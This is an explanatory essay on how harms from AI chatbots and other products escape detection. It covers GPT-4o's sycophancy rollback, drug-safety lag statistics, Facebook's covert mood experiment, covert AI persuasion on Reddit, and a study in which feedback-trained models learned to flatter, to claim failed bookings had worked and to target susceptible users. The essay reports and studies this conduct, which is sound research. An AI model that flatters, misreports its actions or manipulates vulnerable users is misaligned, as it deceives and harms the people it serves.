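Someone who used ChatGPT on Wednesday 23 April and again on Saturday could notice the change by comparing the two conversations from memory. But to judge whether the ordinary level of flattery is too high, a user needs some idea of the right level, and few have one. Many users also had no earlier version to remember, since ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in April to 800 million in October.

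Automatic monitoring can have the same bias. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, in less than a week because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in flagged content. If the model had produced flagged content at the higher rate from its first day, the tools would have had no increase to detect.

Gradual drift could therefore make a model as sycophantic as the April update did without alerting anyone. Suppose sycophancy is scored from 0 to 100 and users protest at any jump of 20 points or more. An update that takes a model from 30 to 60 will bring protests over the weekend. Fifteen updates of 2 points each will also take it to 60, but nobody will protest. In an A/B test at each step, users slightly prefer the new version to the one just before it, so the update counts as an improvement. Drift also makes a rollback less effective, because when someone does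 object, restoring the previous version takes the model back only to 58.

GPT-4o may have drifted like this before March 2025, but it is hard to know without regular sycophancy tests. OpenAI's release notes show that the conditions for such drift existed. In August 2024, the company released an update that users tended to prefer and said it could not yet describe exactly how the answers differed.

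The way to catch drift is to give every version of a model the same test and compare the scores with a fixed standard. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared different models in this way, using their replies to accounts of conflicts at home and at work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the least sycophantic, while Qwen 3.6 Plus, DeepSeek V4 and Grok 4.20 Reasoning scored in the middle of the range or above it. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic examined conversations with Claude and found sycophancy in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

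One test is not enough, though. When *LLM Spirals of Delusion* repeated an earlier test about two months later, the balance between good and bad behaviour had reversed for the API version of GPT-5, while GPT-4o's results were roughly the same.

### Whether public correction worked

The episode can also be read more favourably. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) reports that Altman noticed the problem on a Friday and his team shipped a first fix by Sunday. Lambert thinks OpenAI handled the response very well. The uproar over this sudden failure also drew attention to ChatGPT's milder, steady sycophancy. It sped up work on the tests for it that OpenAI lacked, and the company then trained GPT-5 to flatter less.

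The rollback is evidence that public correction can work, at least when a fault appears suddenly and annoys people, and the company has an older version ready to restore. It is much weaker evidence about faults that users enjoy. The alarm came from people Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users", who were not the people most at risk. Someone who asks about a soggy cereal café as a joke can recognise flattery, but other people believed the praise, and some seem to have acted on it. The AI researcher Connor Leahy, quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said that when the update came out he began to receive at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" a day, though he called this purely anecdotal.

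The vocal users could protest on behalf of everyone else only because they had the same model as everyone else and disliked it. They would have had nothing to post if the model had flattered only the people who believed the flattery, as models have learned to do in experiments on training with user feedback.

Complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the most sycophantic version of GPT-4o in five days, but public pressure can also bring a sycophantic model back. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on 7 August, many users were angry about losing the older model. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes their reaction on Reddit the next day. Some objected to the quality of GPT-5's answers, so they were not simply demanding flattery. By 13 August, OpenAI had made GPT-4o available again to all paying users, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. OpenAI did not retire it from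 ChatGPT until February 2026.

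## Thalidomide, rofecoxib and Facebook: why an increase in a common trouble is noticed late

Users could object to the April version of GPT-4o because they saw the flattery in their own conversations. Other harms can be detected only by counting cases and comparing the total with the *baseline*, the rate at which the outcome would occur anyway. The higher the baseline, the harder it is to notice an increase. Thalidomide caused limb defects that doctors hardly ever saw otherwise, while rofecoxib caused extra heart attacks in patients at an age when heart attacks are already common.

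### A rare injury and a common one

Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in West Germany in 1957. It also relieved morning sickness, so doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women. If a woman took it between about the 20th and 36th day after conception, it could stop the baby's long bones from forming, so the hands grew almost directly from the shoulders. It could also damage the eyes, ears, heart and kidneys. These defects all occur without the drug, but rarely together, as Vargesson (2015) notes in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*.

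Suppose a hospital normally sees one such baby in ten years. The probability of seeing three in a single year by chance is about 1 in 6,500, or about 1 in 870 if the true rate is double what its doctors think. A few cases are therefore enough to make a doctor look for a cause. In 1961 two doctors, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, independently identified thalidomide as the cause. By 1962 it was off the market in most of the 46 countries that had sold it, and the wave of defects ended.

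Recognising the harm still took four or five years, and by then the drug had injured more than 10,000 children. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* dates the first isolated case to 1956, and *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* mentions reports of malformed newborns in 1959. According to Vargesson, people at first missed or denied the link between such reports and thalidomide. The United States escaped largely because Frances Kelsey, a physician at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug. Reports of nerve damage in adults and the possible effects in pregnancy had worried her before anyone recognised the pattern of birth defects.

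Thalidomide probably also caused miscarriages, which are common. Doctors reported an increase at the time, but nobody knows how many pregnancies the drug ended.

Merck sold rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. It was on the market from 21 May 1999 to 30 September 2004, and doctors prescribed it to more than 80 million patients (Kravitz, 2006, *Author's Reply*). In one large trial, ordinary doses roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks. About one in a hundred such patients would have had a heart attack each year without the drug. A doctor with a hundred of them would therefore expect one heart attack a year without the drug and two with it, and would have no reason to find the second one odd.

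Doctors reported very few heart attacks as suspected side effects of rofecoxib before it was withdrawn. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the World Health Organization's collection of suspected side effects. The first report linking rofecoxib to an acute heart attack arrived at the end of 2003, and the reports passed the usual threshold for an alarm only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. The collection eventually held 2,422 such reports, and 93 per cent of them concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported only after the risk became public. The search used a narrow list of diagnostic terms, so it may have missed some earlier reports.

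| | Thalidomide | Rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|
| On sale | 1957 to November 1961 in West Germany | May 1999 to September 2004 |
| First signal | Isolated case in 1956, more reports in 1959 | Trial results in 2000 |
| Recognition | 1961 | September 2004 |
| Detection lag, L | 4 to 5 years | 5 years 4 months |
| Who noticed | Individual doctors | Researchers running a trial |
| Estimated victims | More than 10,000 children | 88,000 to 140,000 in the United States |

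The two lags are similar, but rofecoxib's victims were far more numerous, and doctors treating them one at a time might never have noticed.

The estimate for rofecoxib comes from *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005). It counts extra cases of serious coronary heart disease, many of them fatal. The researchers started from 106.7 million US prescriptions and assumed the risks seen in two of Merck's trials, a doubling at standard doses and a fivefold increase at high ones. Their own data suggested smaller risks. They studied 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers. Compared with people who had stopped taking such painkillers, patients on standard doses of rofecoxib had 1.23 times the odds of serious heart trouble, a difference that could have been due to chance, and those on high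 doses had 3 times the odds. With those ratios, the same calculation gives roughly 31,000 to 50,000 cases. The ratios are uncertain because only 68 of the 8,143 people in the study who had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death were taking rofecoxib at the time, ten of them at a high dose.

A worldwide figure of 1.3 million also circulates. It comes from multiplying the excess found in a three-year trial by all 80 million users, many of whom probably took the drug for much less time.

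### How the warning of 2000 was explained away

Merck had evidence of the danger about a year after the launch. In its VIGOR trial, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either a high dose of rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen, so that the drugs' effects on the stomach could be compared. Rofecoxib caused fewer stomach problems, but 0.5 per cent of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen. The FDA received the results in June 2000.

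None of the patients took a placebo, so the gap could have arisen because rofecoxib caused heart attacks or because naproxen prevented them. The investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart much as aspirin does, according to a later review, *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. Topol (2004) complained in *Failing the Public Health* that the message became that naproxen was good for the heart and rofecoxib did it no harm.

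For naproxen alone to explain a fivefold gap, it would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, pooled studies of naproxen and found that it prevented about 14 per cent, which would produce a ratio of only 1.16. Those studies mostly appeared from 2002 onwards, so nobody could have made that check in 2000. But Jüni and colleagues also pooled the rofecoxib trials, including some that compared it with a placebo or painkillers other than naproxen. By the end of 2000, the pooled trials showed more than twice as many heart attacks with rofecoxib, and the ratio did not clearly depend on what the comparison patients had taken.

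APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon, settled the argument over the drug's risk to the heart. Researchers gave 2,586 patients either rofecoxib or a placebo for up to three years. Forty-five patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 25 on the placebo. The excuse for VIGOR's results had been that the comparison drug protected the heart. A placebo does not, so that excuse could not explain APPROVe, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib. Topol wrote that the harm had come to light only "by happenstance".

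If recognition came with APPROVe, the detection lag, L, was five years and four months, and the response took almost no time. If VIGOR should have been enough, L was 13 months and the response time, R, was more than four years. A label warning in April 2002 was a partial response. Merck's spokesman Heinley (2006), in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called suggestions that the company had acted improperly "simply false". *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), by the editors of the journal that had published VIGOR, had already reported inaccuracies in the article's data.

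### When an excess shows

Simple algebra shows why extra cases of a common illness are so hard to see. Let B be the number of cases that would occur without the suspected cause. If the cause multiplies the rate by r, the *relative risk*, there will be rB cases, an excess of (r − 1)B.

Two kinds of error can hide this excess. The number of cases varies by chance from year to year, typically by about √B. Investigators may also have the baseline wrong. If their estimate is uncertain by a proportion s, the typical error is sB. The two errors are independent, so their squares add, and the typical total error is √(B + s²B²). To avoid constant false alarms, investigators pay attention only when the excess is more than z times that error. They often choose z = 2, at which chance alone produces a false excess about once in forty tries. The condition is then

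(r − 1)B > z √(B + s²B²)

and dividing both sides by B gives

r − 1 > z √(1/B + s²)

As the population grows, B grows and 1/B shrinks towards zero. But s stays the same, so the smallest detectable excess never falls below zs. More years of data do not lower this limit either, unless they also improve the estimate of the baseline.

Psychosis is a useful example because researchers have often measured how many people develop it. In *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019) combined results from many countries and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 adults a year. If a chatbot had 100 million adult users who would develop psychosis at that rate without it, we would expect 26,600 new cases among them a year. If investigators knew this number exactly, they could detect an excess of 1.2 per cent, or about 330 cases. If they were unsure of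 it by 10 per cent, they could miss any excess below 20 per cent, or up to about 5,300 cases a year.

| Users | Expected cases a year | Smallest visible excess if the baseline is exact | Smallest visible excess if it is uncertain by 10% | Extra cases that could stay hidden at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 266 | 12.3% | 23.5% | 62 |
| 100 million | 26,600 | 1.2% | 20.0% | 5,300 |
| 1 billion | 266,000 | 0.4% | 20.0% | 53,000 |

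When the usual rate of a problem is uncertain, growing from 100 million users to a billion doesn't make an increase easier to detect, and ten times as many people can be harmed without anyone noticing.

The 10 per cent is close to the uncertainty in the published average. Jongsma and colleagues give a range of 22.0 to 31.7, or a typical error of about 9 per cent. The real uncertainty is probably larger for the users of a particular chatbot, because the rate varied greatly between places and almost four-fifths of the studies came from Europe. The rate also depended on the counting method. For schizophrenia, studies based on population registers found about 2.5 times the rate of those that counted people arriving at clinics. A country that counts cases the same way every year could do better by using its own past rate as the baseline, but only if nothing else was changing the rate.

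The calculation is optimistic in other ways too. It assumes that somebody counts every case and knows which patients used the chatbot. The hospital searches for chatbot-related psychosis could not do this. An excess that only just meets the condition would also show up in only about half of all years, because chance can lower the count as well as raise it.

### A better baseline

Investigators can get a much better baseline from a *comparison group*, similar people over the same period who were not exposed to the suspected cause. If the comparison group is the same size and has C cases, C serves as the estimate of B, and its uncertainty is about 1/√C. The condition becomes

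r − 1 > z √(1/B + 1/C)

Now both terms shrink as the groups grow, so larger numbers help again. This is how APPROVe, a trial with 2,586 patients, found an excess that doctors treating 80 million had missed. With 25 events in its placebo group, the trial could detect an excess as small as about 57 per cent, and the actual excess was 80 per cent. VIGOR also had a comparison group, and the gap it found was too big to be chance, but the researchers disagreed about how naproxen had affected the baseline.

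Medical records can sometimes supply the comparison without a trial. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, studied British patients who had taken rofecoxib and then had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They compared the three months before each event with earlier periods for the same patient. If done at the time, this analysis would have revealed the danger two years after the launch, while comparing those patients with other rofecoxib users would have revealed it after three. Patadia and colleagues found a strong signal in European records from as early as the third quarter of 2000, though their method did not adjust for other differences between users and non-users, and obtaining the records could have delayed detection by up to a year. Both teams also knew which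 drug and which illness to examine, and nobody monitoring a new product knows that in advance.

### What Facebook's arrival at colleges revealed

Facebook's staged rollout created a comparison group by accident. The site began at Harvard in February 2004 and then admitted other American colleges in stages, partly because its servers could not handle everyone at once. It checked students' college email addresses to keep others out, and did not open to the general public until September 2006. Researchers could therefore use students at colleges still waiting for access to estimate what would have happened without Facebook.

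*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) measured Facebook's effect on students' mental health using the dates on which it reached 775 colleges. Most of the dates came from archived copies of Facebook's front page. The American College Health Association matched the dates to more than 430,000 answers from 17 rounds of a student health survey held between 2000 and 2008.

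The colleges that got Facebook early were more selective, and their students had worse mental health to begin with, so a simple comparison between colleges would have been misleading. The study instead compared changes in mental health, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose depression rises from 25 to 28 per cent at a college that gets Facebook, and from 22 to 23 per cent over the same period at one that doesn't. The first increase is 2 points larger, and the method attributes those 2 points to Facebook. This works only if depression would have risen by the same amount at both colleges without Facebook.

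Facebook's arrival worsened an overall index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to a 2-percentage-point rise in depression from a base of 25 per cent. That is an increase of 8 per cent (r = 1.08 in the detection condition), well below the 20 per cent that an uncertain baseline can hide, so it might never have shown up in national totals.

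Braghieri and colleagues found little sign that the colleges were already diverging before Facebook arrived, which broadly supports the study's main assumption. They also compared students at the same college who had started in different years, and found more harm among those who had used Facebook for longer. But the data were self-reported, and only about 37 per cent of the students invited took part. The study covers an early Facebook that lacked many later features, and its results may not apply to people outside college.

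Braghieri and colleagues first released the result in August 2021, seventeen and a half years after Facebook started. People had suspected well before then that social media harmed mental health, so the delay was in measuring the effect. Much of that delay came after the data had been collected. The last surveys dated from spring 2008, and in principle someone could have made the main comparison soon afterwards, although some of the statistical checks are newer.

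### Withholding a change from random users

An AI developer could create a comparison group by leaving a randomly chosen share of users on the old version of a chatbot when it releases a new one. Random choice makes the groups alike except for chance differences, so the developer would not have to assume, as Braghieri and colleagues did, that the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

In the psychosis example, withholding the new version from 1 per cent of the 100 million users for a year would lower the smallest detectable excess from 20 per cent to about 12 per cent. Withholding it from 10 per cent of users would lower that figure to about 4 per cent, or roughly 1,000 cases.

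The results could come much sooner for signs that appear in the conversations themselves. If 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, as OpenAI estimated, a comparison group of one million would be enough to detect an 8 per cent increase within a week. The detector behind the estimate makes mistakes. If it makes them equally often in both groups, they make a real difference look smaller but cannot create a false one.

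OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update was already a comparison of this kind. To detect harm, the company would have had to record signs of it as well as users' preferences, and keep some users on the old version for months.

Such comparisons can't measure illnesses or broken relationships that never come up in the conversations. To measure those, a developer would need surveys or users' permission to link their accounts to other records.

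The comparison also measures only the difference between two versions, so it would miss the effect of flattery if both flatter people equally. Keeping the same users on one old version for a year would at least reveal the combined effect of many small updates. But the company would have to maintain an outdated model, and some of those users would probably switch to a rival. If one of the updates is a safety fix, users who don't get it may be harmed.

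Experiments can also understate a harm because people affect one another. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, compares an experiment in which one person quits social media to one in which a single tenant gives up smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers. The tenant still breathes everyone else's smoke, so the experiment understates the benefit of the whole building quitting. A chatbot's effects could be understated in the same way. Suppose a new version makes its users 10 per cent more likely to quarrel with relatives, and some of those relatives are in the comparison group. If quarrels in that group rise by 4 per cent as a result, the developer will see a difference of only about 6 per cent.

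Felton's remedy is to randomise whole communities, such as schools, and he suggests doing this for access to generative AI as well. The Facebook study had some of the benefit of this design because whole colleges got access together. The survey had no question about who had an account, so its results include any effect on students who never joined. Randomising communities makes small effects harder to detect, though, because there are far fewer communities than users and they differ from one another in many ways.

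In most experiments on social media, people who have used it for years stop for one to three weeks. As Felton points out, this may reveal little about the effect of starting, because a habit such as comparing oneself with others can outlast the use that caused it. A developer can avoid this problem by withholding a change from some users from the start, so that the comparison group has never had it. If it waits until everyone has the new version, it can only take that version away from some users, and both groups will already have any lasting effects.

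## Covert influence experiments that their subjects did not notice

Facebook ran a randomised comparison of this kind in January 2012, but its aim was to find out whether it could change users' emotions. For one week, it altered the selection of friends' posts that 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds, and it did not tell them.

### A week of altered Facebook feeds

Facebook's feed always leaves out many posts, because friends write more than anyone can read. During the experiment, the software hid more posts containing positive words from some users, and more posts containing negative words from others. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden whenever the user loaded the feed. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, then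 measured what share of the users' own words were positive or negative.

| Posts that Facebook reduced | Change in users' positive words | Change in users' negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |

People's words moved slightly towards the mood of the posts they still saw. Users wrote about 200 words each that week, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the share of positive words is roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the group shown fewer positive posts would have used a smaller share of positive words than a random person from its comparison group about 50.6 per cent of the time. The paper gives its smallest effect as 0.001 standard deviations, but this is probably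 a misprint, because its test statistics imply about 0.01.

It is also unclear how much anyone's feelings changed. "I am not happy" contains a positive word, and people may copy their friends' tone without sharing their mood. Kramer and his co-authors argue that copying can't be the whole explanation, because seeing fewer negative posts also made people use more positive words, but that effect was one of the weaker results.

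The public learned of the experiment more than 28 months later, when the paper appeared on 2 June 2014. The paper said that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they signed up. Verma, the journal's editor, responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent. Users could hardly have discovered the experiment, because they didn't know which posts their feeds had left out, and a missing post might have appeared the next time they looked.

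### AI-written arguments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments from accounts they ran on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view.

The researchers' unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

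- Generic replies used only the post itself.
- Personalised replies also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their posting history.
- "Community aligned" replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content. Even so, the accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

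Personalised replies earned deltas 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and community-aligned ones 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human commenters. Personalisation made little or no difference, since the gap between 18 and 17 per cent could easily be chance.

There is no evidence that any user or moderator identified the accounts before the researchers disclosed them. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the forum's moderators learned of the experiment from a message the researchers sent on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit's top lawyer said the company had not known either, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

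The claim that no user voiced a suspicion is weaker, because it comes only from the researchers' draft. Munger quotes their plan, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, to delete any comment that explicitly mentioned being AI-generated, which would have removed the most obvious giveaways. Users may also have kept their suspicions to themselves. When the moderators announced the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they had to assure users that one of the forum's rules did not forbid discussing these fake accounts. That rule may well have discouraged people from accusing a commenter of being a bot during an ordinary debate.

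Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, and its lawyer said it had been able to detect many of them. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) points out that the order of events is unclear, but the researchers' own list for the moderators included accounts that Reddit had already removed. Removing an account for breaking the site's terms is very different from recognising a campaign to change people's minds. Users whose views had changed heard nothing about the campaign until April.

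The comments looked unusual as a group, but a user who saw only one, from someone who claimed to be a counsellor and cited research, had no reason to find it strange. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label 1,532 of the 1,783 comments that The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts. About 75 per cent cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 65 per cent appealed to first-hand experience. In earlier studies, most human-written counterarguments on the forum made no claim to authority. Those human comments did not come from the same threads, so some of the difference may come from the topics.

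### Why the Reddit results are disputed

The striking comparison, of up to 18 per cent with 3 per cent, has several weaknesses.

The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but discarded those whose authors later deleted them, which left 478. People who deleted their posts may have been less persuaded. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly 70 of the 478 replies earned a delta. Even if none of the discarded replies had earned one, the rate would still be 6.6 per cent, about twice the human figure. Deletions therefore probably don't explain the whole result, but they could have inflated it a good deal.

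The human figure did not come from a randomised group either. Chance decided which kind of AI reply a post got, but no posts were set aside for human replies written with the same effort. An ordinary user writes one quick comment, without sixteen drafts or an invented past. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, raises the possibility that made-up personal stories persuade people whoever writes them, in which case the experiment measured the effect of lying as much as the effect of AI.

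Alpert and Adams note that the study had no controls for bots or trolls, so some of the AI accounts may have been arguing with, and persuading, other AI accounts. A delta also records what someone was willing to say soon after reading a reply, and nobody asked the same users a month later whether they still held the new view.

The researchers eventually decided not to publish, so these questions will probably go unanswered. The experiment is good evidence that accounts posting AI-written text could take part in a debating forum for four months without being publicly exposed, but it doesn't reliably show how much more persuasive they were than a person who tried equally hard.

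### Assistants that lean to one side

A writing assistant can influence people without presenting an argument, because it suggests words for their own text. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set it up to favour one side. People who used it argued for that side more often than people who wrote alone. A survey afterwards showed that their own opinions had shifted the same way, and most of them had not noticed that the assistant was slanted.

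A later chatbot experiment used a subtler slant. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), Wise, Zhou and colleagues asked 336 Americans to rate on an eight-point scale whether defence spending should fall or rise. Each participant then exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots and gave a new rating. All three had the same accurate facts about the budget. One was neutral, one framed the facts in favour of cuts, for instance by stressing schools and healthcare, and one framed them in favour of an increase.

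After one conversation, people who talked to a slanted chatbot had moved towards its side compared with those who talked to the neutral one. But a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured an increase, with some ending up further from its position than they had started. The study covered one topic and measured opinions straight afterwards. It also lost 178 of its 514 recruits, which could bias the result if the people who left were the ones the chatbot annoyed.

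Noticing a model's bias may not do much to protect people from its influence. Wise and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which politically biased models shifted people's budget choices, and recognising the bias did little to prevent this.

### Why there was no complaint to collect

A patient who had a heart attack on rofecoxib at least knew that something was wrong. The people in these experiments had no injury that would give them a reason to call a doctor or a journalist. A Facebook user was slightly gloomier in January, a Reddit user had read a good argument, and someone with a writing assistant had finished a post.

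The new belief also felt like their own. Someone who awards a delta has weighed an argument and found it convincing, which is how people change their minds when nobody is manipulating them. Asked why they changed their mind, they will give the argument. The effect is stronger with a writing assistant, because the person can reread the post and see the opinion in their own text. They can't compare it with what they would have written unaided, so they can't see what the assistant changed.

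The complaints began when people were told that the posts were AI-generated. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported about 1,500 comments under the moderators' announcement. The arguments that had persuaded people had not changed, but readers now knew their source.

In all three kinds of experiment, the researchers revealed the influence because they wanted to publish. A company or government that wanted only to change opinions would have no such motive. The 28-month delay at Facebook therefore reflects how long it took to write and publish a paper, and a campaign that nobody intends to disclose could go unnoticed for much longer. However, a campaign that ran for years would need more staff and leave more records, so it would have more chances to leak.

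### What a poll could detect

If individuals can't report the change, pollsters might still find it in the totals. Suppose a chatbot raises support for some policy from 50 to 51 per cent. With n randomly chosen respondents in each of two polls, the difference between the polls is typically off by √(0.5/n) through chance alone. Pollsters usually want no more than a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, which requires a difference of 1.96 times that error. To have an 80 per cent chance of catching a real shift, they need another 0.84 times the error. A shift of size δ is therefore detectable if

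δ ≥ 2.8 √(0.5/n), or n ≥ 3.92/δ²

| Shift in opinion | Respondents needed in each poll |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1,600 |
| 2 percentage points | 9,800 |
| 1 percentage point | 39,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 3.9 million |

A poll of 1,000 people can reliably detect only shifts of about six percentage points or more. Yet a one-point shift among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would be 12 million people.

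Pollsters can reach 39,000 respondents by combining many smaller polls. This reduces random error but not errors the polls share, such as missing the same kinds of people. Pollsters also have to guess which opinion a chatbot might be shifting.

Two perfectly accurate polls could show that support for a policy had risen by a point, but not whether the cause was a chatbot, a speech, a war or the price of petrol. Facebook could trace a change of one word in a thousand to its own experiment because it had randomly assigned about 155,000 people to each group. An outside pollster can't isolate a chatbot's effect this way because they can't decide who uses one.

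### When small effects cancel and when they add

One could reasonably argue that all this hardly matters, because the effects are small, may fade, and may cancel out among the many influences on people's opinions.

The Facebook effect was small, one missing positive word for every five people, but it came from only one week of slightly different posts. Kramer and his co-authors argued that even their smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. Whether a small average effect matters also depends on how close the outcome is. A one-point shift would reverse a vote heading for 50.4 to 49.6 but not one heading for 70 to 30.

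Fading limits an effect but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose a chatbot moves opinion by 0.1 points each week, and a tenth of the accumulated shift wears off each week. The shift will grow to one full point, where the weekly loss equals the weekly gain, and stay there as long as people keep using the chatbot. If the company then fixes the slant, half of the shift will be gone in about seven weeks. Fading therefore helps mainly by lengthening the time to irreversibility, T, because a late correction can still work.

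Withdrawing covert AI agents might not reverse their influence if people have started to reinforce the new opinion among themselves. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a debate about abortion in which 80 AI agents argued against the majority view of 200 simulated humans. Withdrawing the agents after 10 rounds left opposition only 1 point higher than it would otherwise have been, but waiting until round 30 left it 5.5 points higher. The simulated humans were language models, which may give in more easily than people, so the numbers don't carry over to real debates. The mechanism is still plausible, because people take cues from what those around them seem to think.

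Whether effects cancel depends on their directions. Imagine ten chatbots with equal numbers of users, each of which moves its own users by one point on some question. If each is as likely to push one way as the other, independently of the rest, most of the movement cancels and the overall shift is typically about 0.3 points. If all ten push the same way, nothing cancels and the shift is one point. In general, for k chatbots that each move their users by d, the typical overall shift is

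d √(1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ)

where ρ, the correlation between their directions, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. Adding more chatbots shrinks the shift towards d√ρ but no further. With a correlation of 0.25, half of the effect would remain however many rivals entered the market.

The real correlation is probably in between. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, review research finding that most larger models lean slightly left on average, although they differ from one another and a single model can lean left on reproductive rights and right on immigration. If one company has most of the users, its model's slant reaches all of those users at once, and the number of rivals matters less.

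Even one slanted system won't push everyone the same way, as shown by the liberals who became more opposed to the pro-spending chatbot's position. Opposing campaigns can also cancel each other out, as they often do in elections, where each side sees the other's advertisements and responds. This is less likely in private conversations, where rivals can't see the arguments they would need to answer.

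Some harms add up even when the shifts in opinion cancel. Suppose two brothers have fallen out, and each asks a sycophantic chatbot who was to blame. It tells each that he was right. Their opinions move equally far in opposite directions, so a poll of the two would find no change on average, but they are less likely to make up.

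## A model trained on user approval that learned to single out susceptible users

In the covert experiments, people chose whom to influence and in which direction. A model can also learn to make these choices through training, even if its developers train it only to get good ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with a small model and simulated users.

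### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. It had already had safety training and behaved properly in nearly all of the test conversations. Williams and colleagues then put it through repeated rounds of the same cycle:

1. The chatbot talked to simulated users, each with a different opening situation. Another model had written about 130,000 of these.
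2. A language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

They did this in four settings and stopped when the ratings levelled off. At this stage every simulated user was *susceptible* (the paper's word is "gameable"), meaning a harmful reply could win their approval.

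| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Wants to do something harmful and likes encouragement | To encourage it. It advised a chef who had given up heroin to take a small hit before a critic's visit. |
| Bookings | Asks for a ticket or a table, but the booking system always fails | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
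| Advice on actions | Is unsure about a risky step, and enjoys it if they take it | To play down the risks. It told a transplant patient that skipping one dose of anti-rejection medicine was unlikely to matter much. |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | To agree strongly. It praised Stalin's use of force to a user who thought violence was sometimes necessary. |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

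### When only 2 per cent of users are susceptible

In real life, many people who ask a therapist about their drinking want honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of susceptible and other users. Each conversation began with notes on the user, like those a chatbot might keep from earlier conversations. The notes implied that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

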